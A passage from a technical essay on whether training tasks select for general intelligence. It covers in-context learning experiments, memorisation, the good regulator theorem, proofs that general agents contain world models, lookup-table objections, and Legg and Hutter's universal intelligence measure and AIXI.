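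The number of tasks needed was roughly 16,000 for hidden lists of 8 numbers, 33,000 for lists of 16, and 66,000 for lists of 32. The space of possible lists grows exponentially with their length, so a network that needed training tasks close to every possible list would have needed far more.

### More training can bring memorising back

A general solution that appears during training may not last. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, trained transformers on a version of the same regression problem, on a classification problem, and on guessing the mix of balls in an urn from a series of draws. The networks behaved like memorisers when trained on few tasks and like the general method when trained on many. With a number in between, they behaved like the general method at first and turned into memorisers as training went on.

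Wurgaft and colleagues explain this as a trade-off between loss and complexity. Networks tend to learn simple solutions first, but evidence for a more complex solution with lower loss builds up as training continues. In their model, a network's output is a weighted average of the memorising and general predictions, and the balance between them shifts during training. The model has three adjustable numbers, and it predicted the networks' outputs almost perfectly without any information about the networks' internal weights.

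As a simplified example of the trade-off, suppose a memorised solution takes 1,000,000 more bits to store than the general one but saves 0.01 bits of surprise per example. After a million examples, it has saved 10,000 bits, so the general solution still needs fewer bits in total. After 100 million examples, the saving equals the extra storage, and from then on the memorised solution needs fewer. Doubling the number of tasks might double the extra storage and halve the saving per example, because a denser set of tasks looks more like the full range. The switch to memorising would then take four times as many examples. Wurgaft and colleagues did find that the delay before this switch grew faster than the number of tasks.

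Raventós and colleagues trained their small network four times as long as usual, and its threshold did not move. They concluded that training takes a different course above the threshold. If Wurgaft and colleagues are right about the trade-off, a much longer run could still end in memorising, and the earlier experiments were too short to rule this out.

The dispute matters only if the set of tasks is fixed. If every example comes from a new task, the general method has the lowest loss and memorising old tasks doesn't help. With a fixed set, more optimisation can make a large system narrower, which is a serious problem for any plan to reach superintelligence by training ever harder on the same tasks.

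Adding tasks can also make the general solution harder to reach. In one of Kirsch and colleagues' experiments, the loss hardly moved for about 35,000 training steps, then fell sharply as the transformer began to learn from its examples. More tasks made this plateau longer, and some runs were still stuck on it when training ended at 50,000 steps. Larger batches of examples shortened the plateau.

Making the tasks less evenly varied also helped. When the researchers kept the same labelling for part of each batch, the network memorised that easy part first, then learned the general solution without going through the flat stretch. They suspect that language contains similar easy parts, which would help training get started.

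### Many tasks inside one

All these experiments used large sets of tasks that researchers had designed. In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) tested whether ordinary-looking data could have the same effect. They used Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters from many alphabets. A transformer saw eight characters with their labels and then had to label a ninth. Each character kept the same label throughout training, so the network could succeed either by memorising the labels or by looking for the same character among the eight.

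The researchers tested whether the network had learned to use the examples or to rely on memory. They first gave it two new characters with randomly assigned labels, so it could do better than 50% only by using the examples. They also tested it on familiar characters that were not among the eight examples, so that only memory could help.

In-context learning needed data with two properties. The first was burstiness, meaning that an item tends to appear several times close together, as a name does in a news story. In a bursty sequence, the character in question appeared three times among the eight. The second was a large number of characters, each of them rare. In-context learning improved as the number rose from 100 to 1,600, and again when the researchers rotated and flipped the images to get 12,800. It also improved when a character could have several labels, or when its handwriting varied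 more. This variation made both in-context learning and memorising harder, but it hurt memorising more.

In most of these experiments, the network became good at one strategy at the expense of the other. It kept both only when some characters were common and most were rare. The best mix roughly followed Zipf's law, under which the tenth most common item appears a tenth as often as the most common one. The network then memorised the common characters and used the examples for new ones. Words in natural languages follow roughly the same law, which may help explain why language models both know a lot and learn from their prompts. The match could be a coincidence, though, since the best mix may depend on the details of training.

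The data had this effect only on transformers. Recurrent networks, an older type that reads a sequence while updating a fixed-size memory, never did better than chance at in-context learning in these tests. Kirsch and colleagues compared several architectures and found a likely reason. How well a network learned from examples depended mostly on how much information it could carry forward from them, and much less on its number of adjustable weights.

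Even one unbroken stream of data can act like many tasks. Ortega and colleagues argue that a predictor with a finite memory has only so many memory states, so if it reads an endless sequence, it must return to at least one of them again and again. The world may be in a different state each time, so every return is like the start of a new task that the predictor has to identify. Training it to predict well after each return is then a form of learning to learn. However, they note that developers cannot easily control what it learns this way.

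David Silver, Satinder Singh and colleagues took the idea of a single rich task much further in *Reward Is Enough* (2021). They proposed that maximising one reward in a complex enough world could produce all the abilities we associate with intelligence, because those abilities help to get the reward. A squirrel whose only goal is to find enough food, for example, still needs to see, remember, plan and deal with other squirrels. Peter Vamplew and colleagues replied in *Scalar Reward Is Not Enough* that a single number represents conflicting goals poorly.

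Another objection is that a goal can require many abilities without requiring a high level of any of them. Squirrels have faced this problem in a very rich world for millions of years without becoming highly intelligent. The proposal also mainly addresses whether a goal would reward general intelligence, and leaves open whether selection could produce it.

DeepMind tried a middle course with XLand (2021) and AdA (2023), training agents in simulated three-dimensional worlds. A computer generated the terrain, objects and goals, so the agents met a huge variety of games. The XLand agents could play many games they had not trained on. AdA could work out an unfamiliar game in a few attempts, about as quickly as people did. These are impressive examples of learning to learn, but the games all drew on the same stock of objects, movements and goals, so the capacity argument may treat them as one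 very large family.

Complex structure can make data rich, as variety does. *Intelligence at the Edge of Chaos* (2024) describes transformers trained to predict simple cellular automata, which are rows of cells that switch on and off according to a fixed rule. Transformers trained on rules with complex but structured behaviour later learned reasoning puzzles and predicted chess moves better than those trained on very simple or nearly random ones. This fits the view that training needs patterns that exist but are hard to find.

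### Is there a common core to find?

The capacity argument predicts some shared method but doesn't specify which. In *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), Evan Hubinger and colleagues suggested that it might be search, in which the system looks through possible actions for one that meets some objective. Training can apply only a limited amount of optimisation. It can tune the system for each situation separately, or it can improve a procedure that works out what to do when a situation arises. As situations become more varied, each one gets less separate tuning, so improving the procedure becomes more effective. A learned search could still be as narrow as AlphaZero's search through chess moves.

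Nate Soares, an AI alignment researcher, goes much further. He thinks that many different training scenarios teach an AI system the same lessons about how to think accurately and usefully, and that these lessons rest on a simple logical structure. He compares this to the way the laws of arithmetic cover countless facts about people pooling and sharing apples. He therefore calls general ability an "attractor well", meaning that systems will develop it if training pushes them far enough. His main example is humans, who landed on the Moon without generations of selection for rocket engineering.

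*A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* gives two reasons to expect such a core. The first is probability theory, where a few simple requirements for consistent reasoning lead to a single set of rules. The second is that any agent is smaller than the world it lives in, so it has to work with summaries. A ball follows different rules from the particles that make it up, and a market follows different rules from both. The essay argues that an agent can't know in advance what the next level of description will look like, so it needs to be able to model anything.

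The experiments give some support to the idea of an attractor. Above their threshold, Raventós and colleagues' networks learned the formula that covers all possible tasks, although a memorised solution would have scored better. Networks trained on many tasks, but not those trained on few, also ended up in the same basin of the loss landscape as a network trained on an unlimited number. But every task in that experiment had the same form, and the general solution was a one-line formula. Nobody knows whether the varied problems of the real world share a solution nearly as simple.

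Probability theory supports the idea of one general solution less than it seems to. The two coin predictors described earlier use the same rules of inference, but one learns that a coin lands heads 10% of the time and the other never does, only because their training gave them different priors. Even if every good reasoner shares a simple core, most of its ability may come from its expectations about the world, which it has to get from its tasks.

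The argument about levels of description also assumes too much, because an agent needs to model only the levels that affect its score. Beavers do well without understanding chemistry, and a chess program doesn't need to model markets. Only tasks that keep presenting a system with new kinds of things require the ability to model anything.

The essay itself describes an alternative to a common core when it explains how language models can solve an equation with a made-up variable name such as "vulpnftj", which almost certainly never appeared in their training. According to the essay, the models contain a tree of modules with blanks to fill in. Modules low in the tree handle a variable, higher ones solve an equation, and still higher ones do mathematics. Such a system adapts only in ways that its training has prepared it for.

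The essay grants that a large enough tree would amount to general intelligence, but says that getting there this way could be ruinously inefficient. Whether it would be depends on how many truly different kinds of problem there are, as in the example of the task families, and nobody has counted them. The essay also said that language models had made no scientific breakthroughs, but this was a judgement about the models of 2023 and is weak evidence now.

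A commenter on the essay argued that the history of AI counts against a common core, because engineers managed to build logic, planning, language and art separately, as they had with chess and Go. The author answered that without a common core, the world should be harder for people to understand. We might see octopuses regularly succeed by methods that no human could follow, yet people always seem able to work out what an animal is doing and why. This is some evidence that human understanding is very broad, but weaker evidence that other successful minds must work the same way. People still cannot explain in detail how large neural networks reach most of their answers.

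## When a task requires a model of the world

If capable systems share a common core, it probably includes a world model, because a system that can predict the effects of its actions can use those predictions for many purposes. But a world model could be useful without being necessary, so some researchers have tried to prove that any system that performs well enough on certain tasks must contain one, however it was made. If such a proof holds, we can tell that a task selects for a world model without training a system on it.

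### The good regulator theorem

The best-known attempt to prove that a task requires a model comes from cybernetics, the study of control in machines and animals. Conant and Ashby (1970) considered regulators, which keep a result steady despite disturbances. Their examples include an airport control tower and a hunter who adjusts his aim to a pheasant's flight. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, they claimed to have proved that regulation requires a model, and concluded that a brain that is good at keeping its owner alive must learn by forming models of its surroundings.

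In their set-up, the state of the system, S, and the regulator's action, R, determine an outcome, Z. Success means making the entropy of the outcome, H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log p(z), as low as possible. Entropy measures how widely the outcomes vary and is zero if the outcome is always the same.

Suppose an optimal regulator sometimes responds to the same state with an action that leads to outcome A and sometimes with one that leads to outcome B. If A happens 60% of the time overall and B 40%, the entropy of the outcomes is 0.97 bits. Choosing A slightly more often, so that the split becomes 70 to 30, lowers the entropy to 0.88 bits, which means the regulator was not optimal. So in any given state, all the actions that an optimal regulator uses must lead to the same outcome, and it can always use the same one without increasing the entropy. The simplest optimal regulator's action is then a function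 of the system's state, and Conant and Ashby call such a regulator a model of the system.

This is a very weak sense of "model". If one valve setting gives a steady flow whatever the pressure upstream, a regulator that leaves the valve at that setting is optimal. Its action is a function of the pressure only because a constant counts as a function. Conant and Ashby also acknowledged that some optimal regulators are not models even in this sense, although these are all needlessly complex.

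*A straightforward explanation of the good regulator theorem* reports that the 1970 paper has more than 1,700 citations, although people dispute whether it proves what its title claims. *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle* (Thobani, 2024) argues that this theorem and a related principle from control theory define "internal model" so loosely that the term covers systems that use no model. If so, they provide no evidence that good performance requires one.

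### Wentworth's repair

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, made similar criticisms in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021). He pointed out that the original proof lets the regulator see the system's state directly, so a device that copies its input to its output would count as a model. He then looked for conditions under which a regulator really would have to build a model.

In his version, the regulator sees some data about the system and decides what to store before it learns which problem it has to solve. It must then choose an action using the new information and what it stored.

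Suppose a system watches ten tosses of a coin with an unknown bias, writes a note, and later has to bet on the next toss using only the note. If the odds are always even, one bit is enough to record which side came up more often. If the odds could be anything, the best bet depends on how likely heads is, so the note has to record the number of heads. That number has 11 possible values, which take about 3.5 bits. The smallest sufficient note leaves out the order of the tosses, because recording the full sequence would take ten bits and never improve a bet.

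Wentworth proved that, in general, the smallest store of information that still allows optimal decisions is equivalent to the Bayesian posterior, which is the set of probabilities a perfect reasoner would give to each possible state of the system after seeing the data. The result requires the regulator to make optimal decisions, store as little as possible, and receive the data before it knows the problem. It also requires the possible problems to be varied enough that any two different posteriors call for different choices in at least one problem.

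This theorem is an exact version of the capacity argument, with limited storage and a wide range of problems. Neural networks go through roughly the same two stages, because their weights must store what they learned from the training data before new inputs arrive. But real networks are neither optimal nor as compact as possible, so the theorem describes a tendency in them rather than a guarantee.

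Wentworth then proposed a research programme in *Selection Theorems* (2021). A selection theorem would show the kind of internal structure that evolution, training or economic competition favours across a broad class of environments. He was interested in what goals and world models are made of and how they connect to each other and to the world.

Some existing theorems show an incentive for a certain structure: for any strategy without it, another strategy does strictly better. *Selection Theorems* notes that such results do not directly address selection, although we would expect the better strategy to win if all else is equal. All else may not be equal if training can't reach that strategy.

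### Goals, depth and failure

The strongest result so far applies to agents that can pursue many goals, and it bears on an old dispute in robotics and AI. In 1991, the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that the world is its own best model, and that intelligent behaviour could come from perceiving and acting without any internal representation. Many later developers trained agents "model-free", rewarding good actions without requiring predictions, partly because accurate models of the real world are hard to learn. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved that there is a limit to how general an agent can become without learning a model of the world.

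The paper assumes an environment with a finite number of states. At each step, the agent sees the current state, s, and chooses an action, a. The environment then moves to a new state, s′, with a fixed probability, P. The agent must have at least two actions to choose from and be able to get from any state to any other. The paper defines a world model as a set of estimates of these probabilities.

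A simple goal is to reach one of a set of states, either at the next step or eventually. An agent may also need to achieve several goals in order, and may be able to choose between sequences. A maintenance robot, for instance, could either carry out a series of repairs or find an engineer and report the fault. The depth of a goal, n, is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence.

The agent need not be perfect. Its failure rate, δ, measures how far it falls short of the best possible agent. If the best agent would achieve a goal 80% of the time, an agent with δ = 0.1 must achieve it at least 72% of the time. The theorem assumes that the agent meets this standard for every goal up to depth n. It then follows that somebody who sees only the agent's choices can calculate an estimate, P̂, of every transition probability, with an error of at most

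|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

Suppose the true probability is 0.5 and δ is 0.1. At depth 11, the error is at most 0.24, so the estimate could be anywhere from 0.26 to 0.74. The maximum error falls to 0.075 at depth 101 and 0.024 at depth 1,001. Longer goals can make up for a high failure rate. If an agent succeeds only a tenth as often as the best possible one, but does so for every goal up to depth 1,001, the estimate is still within about 0.07 of the true probability.

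### How choices reveal probabilities

Richens and colleagues proved this by giving the agent choices between two incompatible goals. Suppose pulling a lever opens a door 30% of the time, and someone wants to learn this figure from the agent. They ask the agent to press either a green or a red button and then pull the lever ten times. The agent succeeds if it presses green and the door opens at most k times, or if it presses red and the door opens more than k times. The button it presses shows which outcome it is aiming for.

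Skill makes no difference after that. The agent can always get back to the lever eventually, and there is no time limit, so its chance of success depends only on the lever:

| k | Chance of at most k openings | Chance of more than k openings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 85% |
| 2 | 38% | 62% |
| 3 | 65% | 35% |
| 4 | 85% | 15% |

A perfect agent presses red when k is 2 or less and green when k is 3 or more. It switches at 3 out of 10, which gives an estimate of 0.3. An agent with δ = 0.1 has to switch at the same place, because choosing wrongly at k = 2 or k = 3 would lower its success rate by far more than a tenth of the best possible rate. An agent with δ = 0.5 could switch anywhere from 2 to 4, so the estimate could be from 0.2 to 0.4.

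Each pull adds two sub-goals, getting to the lever and getting the required result, and the button adds one. A goal with ten pulls therefore has depth 21, and one with 50 pulls has depth 101. More pulls make the estimate more precise, so the error shrinks as the depth grows.

The method needs no access to the agent's internals, and it is the same for every agent and environment that meet the assumptions. Researchers who look for world models inside networks, including networks trained only to predict text or game moves, usually have to analyse the network's internal activity.

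The result also differs from older theorems that attribute beliefs to an agent if its preferences are consistent. In 1954, the statistician Leonard Savage showed that an agent whose preferences meet certain conditions behaves as if it had beliefs and maximised its expected satisfaction. Richens and colleagues note that those beliefs may be unrelated to the real environment, and that one could even fit a model to an agent that acts at random. Their theorem requires the agent to succeed in the real environment, so the estimates have to be close to the true probabilities.

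### An experiment with imperfect agents

The theorem's main assumption is that an agent's failure rate is limited on every goal. Real agents break this assumption, since they may be excellent at most goals of a given depth and fail completely at a few. To find out how much this matters, Richens and colleagues generated random environments with 20 states and five actions, and trained agents on 500 to 10,000 steps of random movement. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee applied to none of the agents.

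The researchers then estimated the transition probabilities from the agents' choices, using a simpler method than the one in the proof. The table gives the average error.

| Steps of experience | Goals of depth 10 | Goals of depth 50 | Goals of depth 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.077 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.031 |

The method worked well despite the complete failures. Increasing the goal depth beyond 50 hardly reduced the error, probably because the remaining error came from what the agents hadn't learned. With 20 states and five actions, there are 100 state-action combinations, so 500 steps give an agent only about five observations of each.

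But these agents were built to learn an explicit model of the environment and plan with it. The experiment shows that the method can recover a model from an imperfect agent's choices. It does not address the more interesting question of whether agents trained without a model develop one anyway.

### Short goals and rare events

At depth 1, the formula divides by zero and gives no limit on the error. Richens and colleagues proved separately that no method based on the agent's choices could do better. If an agent's goals all have to come true immediately after its first action, its choices put no limit on any transition probability, even if the agent is perfect.

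An agent with only immediate goals needs to know which action is best, but not how good it is. If one lever opens a door 90% of the time and another 20%, the agent should pull the first, and the same is true if the figures are 50% and 40%. In the extreme case where every action has the same effects, any choice is optimal, whatever the probabilities are.

The model can also miss rare events. If a transition has a probability of 0.001, with δ = 0.1 and a depth of 101, the formula allows an error of 0.0047, nearly five times the probability. An agent could treat the event as impossible and still meet the standard. Guaranteeing an estimate within 10% of the true value would require a depth of about 222,000.

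A task selects for a detailed world model only if the score depends on the details. Long sequences make common events matter, since small errors in predicting them add up. But an event that happens once in a thousand tries has little effect on most goals, even if it is disastrous. The theorem scores a goal only as achieved or not achieved, though, and a task with a huge penalty for one rare disaster might still reward learning about it.

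### Random choices and hidden states

Richens and colleagues assumed that the agent always makes the same choice in the same circumstances and that it sees the full state of its environment. Cifuentes (2026) removed both assumptions in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*.

If an agent chooses at random, the experimenter looks at which option it chooses more often. This requires δ to be less than one half, because an agent that always tosses a fair coin between the two goals achieves at least half of the best possible success rate, yet the experimenter learns nothing from its choices. The error still falls towards zero as the goals get longer, but the guarantee is weaker than for an agent that does not randomise. If P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.12 at depth 101 and 0.032 at depth 1,001, compared with 0.075 and 0.024 without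 randomising.

More surprisingly, Cifuentes's theorem extends to hidden states. It holds even if every state looks the same to the agent, so that it never knows where it is. This is possible because the test goals don't require the agent to find its way around, or to notice when it has achieved them. With no time limit, it can wander at random until it reaches the lever, and only its first decision requires knowledge.

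Cifuentes explains that this depends on defining the goals by the true states of the environment, which the agent cannot see. If the goals referred only to what the agent observes, an agent in a world where everything looks the same could be optimal without knowing any of the probabilities. A penalty for slowness might also make the theorem false. The result is therefore weaker evidence about real agents, which usually have limited time and receive feedback based on what somebody can observe.

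Cifuentes also showed that much simpler goals are enough if the agent does not randomise. In the lever example, "at most three openings in ten pulls" covers 176 sequences of results, and the two options together cover all 1,024. With 50 pulls there would be about 10¹⁵ sequences. Cifuentes needs only two sequences, a run of openings and a run of failures. The agent chooses which one to aim for, and the experimenter changes the lengths of the runs.

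With our lever, the probability of one opening is 0.3, of three failures in a row 0.343, and of four in a row 0.24. A perfect agent will therefore choose three failures over one opening, but one opening over four failures. We can infer from these two choices that P lies between about 0.276 and 0.318. With longer runs, the error shrinks roughly as (log n)/n, which is faster than in the original theorem's general formula.

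### Changed conditions and causes

These results all concern new goals in an environment that stays the same. An agent might also have to adapt when the environment changes, which Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt studied in 2024. As Richens and colleagues describe the result, an agent that can adapt to a large enough set of changes must have learned a causal model, which captures what causes what.

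Adapting to changes in the environment requires more knowledge than pursuing new goals does. Suppose a boiler has a pressure gauge that responds instantly. An agent can pursue any goal involving the boiler if it knows how each action changes the probability of every combination of pressure and reading. Those probabilities could be the same whether the pressure moves the needle or the needle sets the pressure. But the difference matters if somebody jams the needle. To work out that the pressure can still rise, the agent has to know that the pressure moves the needle, not just how the two usually go together.

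This is a reason for developers who want general intelligence to vary how the training environment works as well as the goals. Varying only the goals rewards knowledge of one set of regularities, while also varying how the environment works rewards knowledge of their causes, which is more likely to remain useful in new situations.

### From a world model to general intelligence

Richens and colleagues conclude that there is no model-free path to general agents. They also suggest that their theorem may help explain how unexpected abilities emerge. If a varied set of training tasks forces an agent to learn a world model, the agent could in principle use that model for goals it never trained on.

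"In principle" matters here because the theorem makes no assumption about how the agent works inside, so it applies equally to a table of stored answers. An environment with 20 states and five actions has 2,000 possible transitions. The proof needs about 50 choices for each transition at depth 101, or roughly 100,000 stored choices, plus a few hundred instructions for getting from one state to another. Somebody could calculate the whole world model from this table, but an agent that only looked up answers in it could not use that information for any other kind of goal.

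A table that covered every goal would be far too large. Even the simplest goals can be defined by any set of the 100 combinations of state and action, and there are about 10³⁰ such sets. The 2,000 transition probabilities and a procedure for planning with them would take much less room. The theorem shows that the agent must contain this information, but only limited capacity gives us reason to expect it in a form that the agent can use for new goals. Richens and colleagues say that they have not shown that an agent uses its model to plan.

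The term "world model" makes this difference easy to overlook. In *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026), Zhu observes that people use it for everything from video generators to learned simulators, and that some count any policy for choosing actions as implicitly containing one. In *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (2025), Virgo, Biehl and colleagues acknowledge that artificial life researchers have built many systems that perform tasks with no apparent model. Their own theorem concerns how an observer can interpret an agent that succeeds at regulation, which may be a useful way to describe the agent but is weaker evidence about what a task will make it learn.

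A world model may not be enough for intelligence, even if the agent can use it. The rules of chess fit on a few pages and are a complete model of how each move changes the board. AlphaZero had these rules from the start, but nearly all of its training went into learning to choose good moves. An agent with an accurate model but poor planning could fail at so many goals that the theorem would not apply to it.

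The theorem also covers only one environment at a time. A robot that could achieve any sequence of goals in one warehouse would contain a good model of that warehouse, but it might be helpless in a kitchen. Such an agent would have broad abilities only if its environment was broad. The assumption that an agent can always return to an earlier state fails in much of the real world. For example, an agent that breaks a machine cannot undo the damage and try again 50 times.

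Finally, the theorem assumes an agent that is already competent at many goals. It implies that any training process that produces such an agent must also have produced a world model, but not that training will succeed. Richens and colleagues infer that building an agent for the real world is at least as hard as learning an accurate model of it. Because the real world is so complicated, this could even be evidence against easy paths to general intelligence.

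The theorem does help with choosing tasks. Its proof uses a small set of simple goals, and Richens and colleagues propose looking for other sets of simple tasks that would force an agent to learn enough about its environment to pursue any goal there. Such tasks might be useful for training general agents, but an agent with enough memory could store the answers to any fixed set of tasks instead of learning about its environment.

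## What sets a ceiling when optimisation grows without bound

A large enough memory can hold the answers to any fixed set of tasks, so the claim that a task produces superintelligence "in the limit" depends on what is growing. It could be the length of the optimiser's search, the size of the system, the amount of data, or the difficulty of the task.

Suppose the task is a fixed list of a million additions of twenty-digit numbers. If only the search grows, the optimiser eventually finds the best system of a given size. If that size is too small to store a million answers, the best system probably has a procedure for adding. If the size grows as well, a table of the answers scores just as highly. If the data grows so that almost every question is new, a table fails unless it covers every possible question. If the numbers get longer without limit, no finite table is enough, but the ordinary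 procedure for adding still works. Adding thousand-digit numbers takes longer than adding twenty-digit ones but no more intelligence, so a task can get harder forever without selecting for greater ability.

In the discussion under *The limit of language models*, the post's author set aside limits from a particular model's structure and treated the variety of the data as the one that matters. This is a reasonable way to study a task separately from the systems that perform it, but if the system has no limits, we no longer have a reason to expect a general solution.

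### A table can pass any finite test

The philosopher Ned Block made a similar point in 1981 about the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in a typed conversation. Block imagined programmers writing down every sensible conversation of a certain length, and a machine that looks up the conversation so far and gives the next line from the list. It could talk about anything as well as a person could, but Block argued that it would have no intelligence of its own, because the programmers had done all the thinking.

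With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, there are 50,000¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹, possible exchanges of 1,000 words. The observable universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms, so nobody could build a table with an entry for each exchange. But if we assume that systems can be any size, this table becomes possible, and no finite test of conversation could then select for intelligence.

A limit on size is not enough by itself, because unlimited computing time can replace storage. Given enough time, a program of a few pages could play perfect chess by examining every possible continuation, while containing no knowledge except the rules of chess.

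The claim therefore needs limits on both. One precise version is that a task selects for superintelligence in the limit if, for every level of general ability, a developer could choose

- a difficulty for the task, and
- a limit on the system's size and computing time,

such that every system within the limit that scores within a fixed margin of the best possible score has at least that level of ability.

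The margin is there because training may stall just short of the best score. The definition covers only what a task gives an incentive for, not whether training can reach it.

The definition is also stricter than necessary for producing superintelligence. A task that stopped rewarding ability at some level far above the best humans would not meet it, but could still produce a superintelligent system.

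### Where scores stop rising

One kind of ceiling is perfect play. Noughts and crosses has only 5,478 possible positions, and a child can learn never to lose. A superintelligence could do no better against a perfect opponent. Legg and Hutter noted in *Universal Intelligence* (2007) that looking five moves ahead is enough for this game but not for chess. Chess is also finite, so a perfect strategy must exist, although nobody knows whether it wins or only draws. That ceiling may be too high for any physical machine to reach, but the extra room for improvement is only in playing chess.

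Noise also limits the score. In a game that Legg and Hutter describe, a player guesses how many heads will come up when two fair coins are tossed. One head comes up half the time, and none or two a quarter of the time each. Always guessing one is therefore right half the time, and no amount of intelligence can improve on that unless the player can observe more about the toss. A player who could measure how fast each coin was spinning as it left the hand might do better, so some of what looks like noise is only missing information.

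Missing information can also leave a question open even when nothing is random. Most people would continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. But the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 gives the same first four numbers, and its fifth is 58. No amount of thought about the four numbers can prove which rule produced them. Legg and Hutter appeal to Occam's razor, which prefers the simplest explanation that fits. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which is about decisions with missing data, rejects this use of the principle. For example, records of patients who all received one drug do not show how they would have done on another. A cleverer analyst might make a better guess from other evidence, but might also need to run a trial. This ceiling is lower for a system that can only study a fixed set of data than for one that can act and see what happens.

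A more intelligent agent can even score lower when the data is misleading. Legg and Hutter imagine someone laying out twenty $10 notes and asking "Yes or no?" about each. Saying "yes" wins each of the first twelve notes, but at the thirteenth the questioner shoots anyone who says "yes". An intelligent player would have learned to say "yes" by then, while one who had not noticed the pattern might survive.

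The last kind of ceiling comes from the judge. Suppose an amateur chess player marks each move by how good it looks. The marks would reward improvement up to about the amateur's own level. Beyond that, a grandmaster's move and a stronger program's move might get the same mark, and a brilliant sacrifice might get a lower one than an ordinary capture. Training would then favour moves that impress amateurs. Scoring moves by the result of the game instead would remove this ceiling, because the rules determine who won even if nobody understands how.

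### A score that covers every computable environment

To avoid all these ceilings, a developer might try to use every possible task at once. Legg and Hutter proposed a measure of intelligence that does this. They define the universal intelligence of an agent π as

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(μ, π)

where the sum runs over all environments μ that a computer program can describe. An environment here is anything that takes the agent's actions and returns observations and rewards, so a game, a prediction problem and a simulated world all count. The agent π is a rule for choosing the next action from everything that has happened so far. V(μ, π) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, which Legg and Hutter require to be at most 1.

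K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity, because a short program can print zeros in a loop, while a long random string has high complexity. The factor 2^(−K(μ)) halves an environment's weight for each extra bit, so an environment that needs ten more bits than another gets 1/1,024 of the weight. Some weighting of this kind is necessary because infinitely many environments can't all have the same positive weight in a finite total.

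Legg and Hutter argue that this measure puts agents in a sensible order. Deep Blue scores very well in the chess environment and badly almost everywhere else, so its total is low. A crude learner that records which actions have led to reward scores higher, because it can exploit simple patterns in many environments. A learner that also remembers its previous action can do well in environments that reward alternating between two actions.

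Planning ahead helps too. In one example, an agent can rest at the bottom of a slide for a small reward, or climb for no reward and then slide down for a reward sixteen times as large. An agent that considers only the next reward rests forever, while one that looks two steps ahead climbs. However far ahead an agent plans, there is some other environment where it would need to plan further.

A complex environment can be easy. Legg and Hutter describe a very complex world that gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does, so even an agent that does nothing performs perfectly. They suggest that a problem is difficult if even its simplest good solution is complex. By that definition, a developer who wants to raise the ceiling must make the simplest good solution more complex, and a more elaborate world may not do that.

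### AIXI and Solomonoff prediction

AIXI, an agent that Hutter introduced in 2000, has the highest possible score on this measure. It combines planning with a prediction method that Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964.

Solomonoff's predictor considers every program that could have produced the data so far. If U is a universal computer, meaning one that can run any program, the predictor gives a string x the probability

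M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p))

where the sum covers the programs p whose output begins with x, and ℓ(p) is the length of p in bits. To predict the next symbol, it compares M for each possible continuation. This is the ideal learner from the discussion of learning to learn, with every program as a possible task.

Solomonoff proved that the predictor learns any computable pattern quickly. If the shortest program for the true source is K bits long, the predictor's expected squared errors over an endless sequence add up to at most K × ln 2. If K is 1,000, the sum is at most about 693. Because the sum is finite, the predictor's errors must shrink towards zero.

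AIXI does the same with environments. It starts with a weight of 2^(−K(μ)) on each environment μ and adjusts the weights as observations come in. It then considers every possible course of future actions and observations, and chooses the action with the highest expected total reward.

No computer can run AIXI, because no algorithm can calculate K for every string. To find the shortest program that prints a string, a computer has to rule out every shorter one. Some of these run forever without printing anything, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can tell them from programs that are just slow. A search may find ever shorter programs that print the string, but it can't always prove that it has found the shortest.

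The planning would be impossible in practice even if K were known. With ten possible actions and ten possible observations at each step, there are 10⁴⁰ possible histories of only 20 steps. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, accept that turning the measure into a usable test is not straightforward.

No computable system can match AIXI, so every real system could score higher, though perhaps only by a tiny amount. An environment that takes 1,000 bits to describe, for example, has a weight of about 10⁻³⁰¹ in the score. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves that a computable system can get arbitrarily close to the maximum by storing AIXI's actions for a limited number of steps. The proof uses a version of the measure in which later rewards count for less. If each step counts 5% less than the one before,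 the first 90 steps carry 99% of the total reward weight, so a system that stored AIXI's actions for those steps would score within 0.01 of the maximum.

With ten possible observations at each step, that table would need about 10⁸⁹ entries, and no general method could calculate them. But the table's existence matters for the precise definition given earlier. If training can't detect improvements smaller than 0.01, even this measure has a ceiling. That ceiling could be extremely high, but removing it would require giving more weight to harder environments as the system improved.

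### The choice of weights

Leike and Hutter's main objection concerns the universal computer that defines K. A program that is short in one programming language may be long in another. This matters little for prediction in the long run, because changing the language adds at most a fixed number of errors, but Leike and Hutter show that AIXI has no such guarantee.

They construct a "dogmatic prior", which gives a high starting probability to a world that behaves normally as long as the agent follows a particular policy, but gives zero reward forever after any departure from it. An agent with this prior follows the policy whenever the policy's expected reward is above some small amount, so it never tests whether departing would really end its rewards.

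Suppose the task is to predict random-looking bits, with a reward of 1 for each correct bit, and the favoured policy gets only every third bit right. AIXI with the dogmatic prior then predicts a third of the bits correctly, while someone tossing a coin gets half. Even a slight distortion of the programming language can cause this. If the agent abandons the policy only when it expects less than 0.001 of the maximum reward, any program written for the original language needs only about ten extra bits to run in the distorted one.

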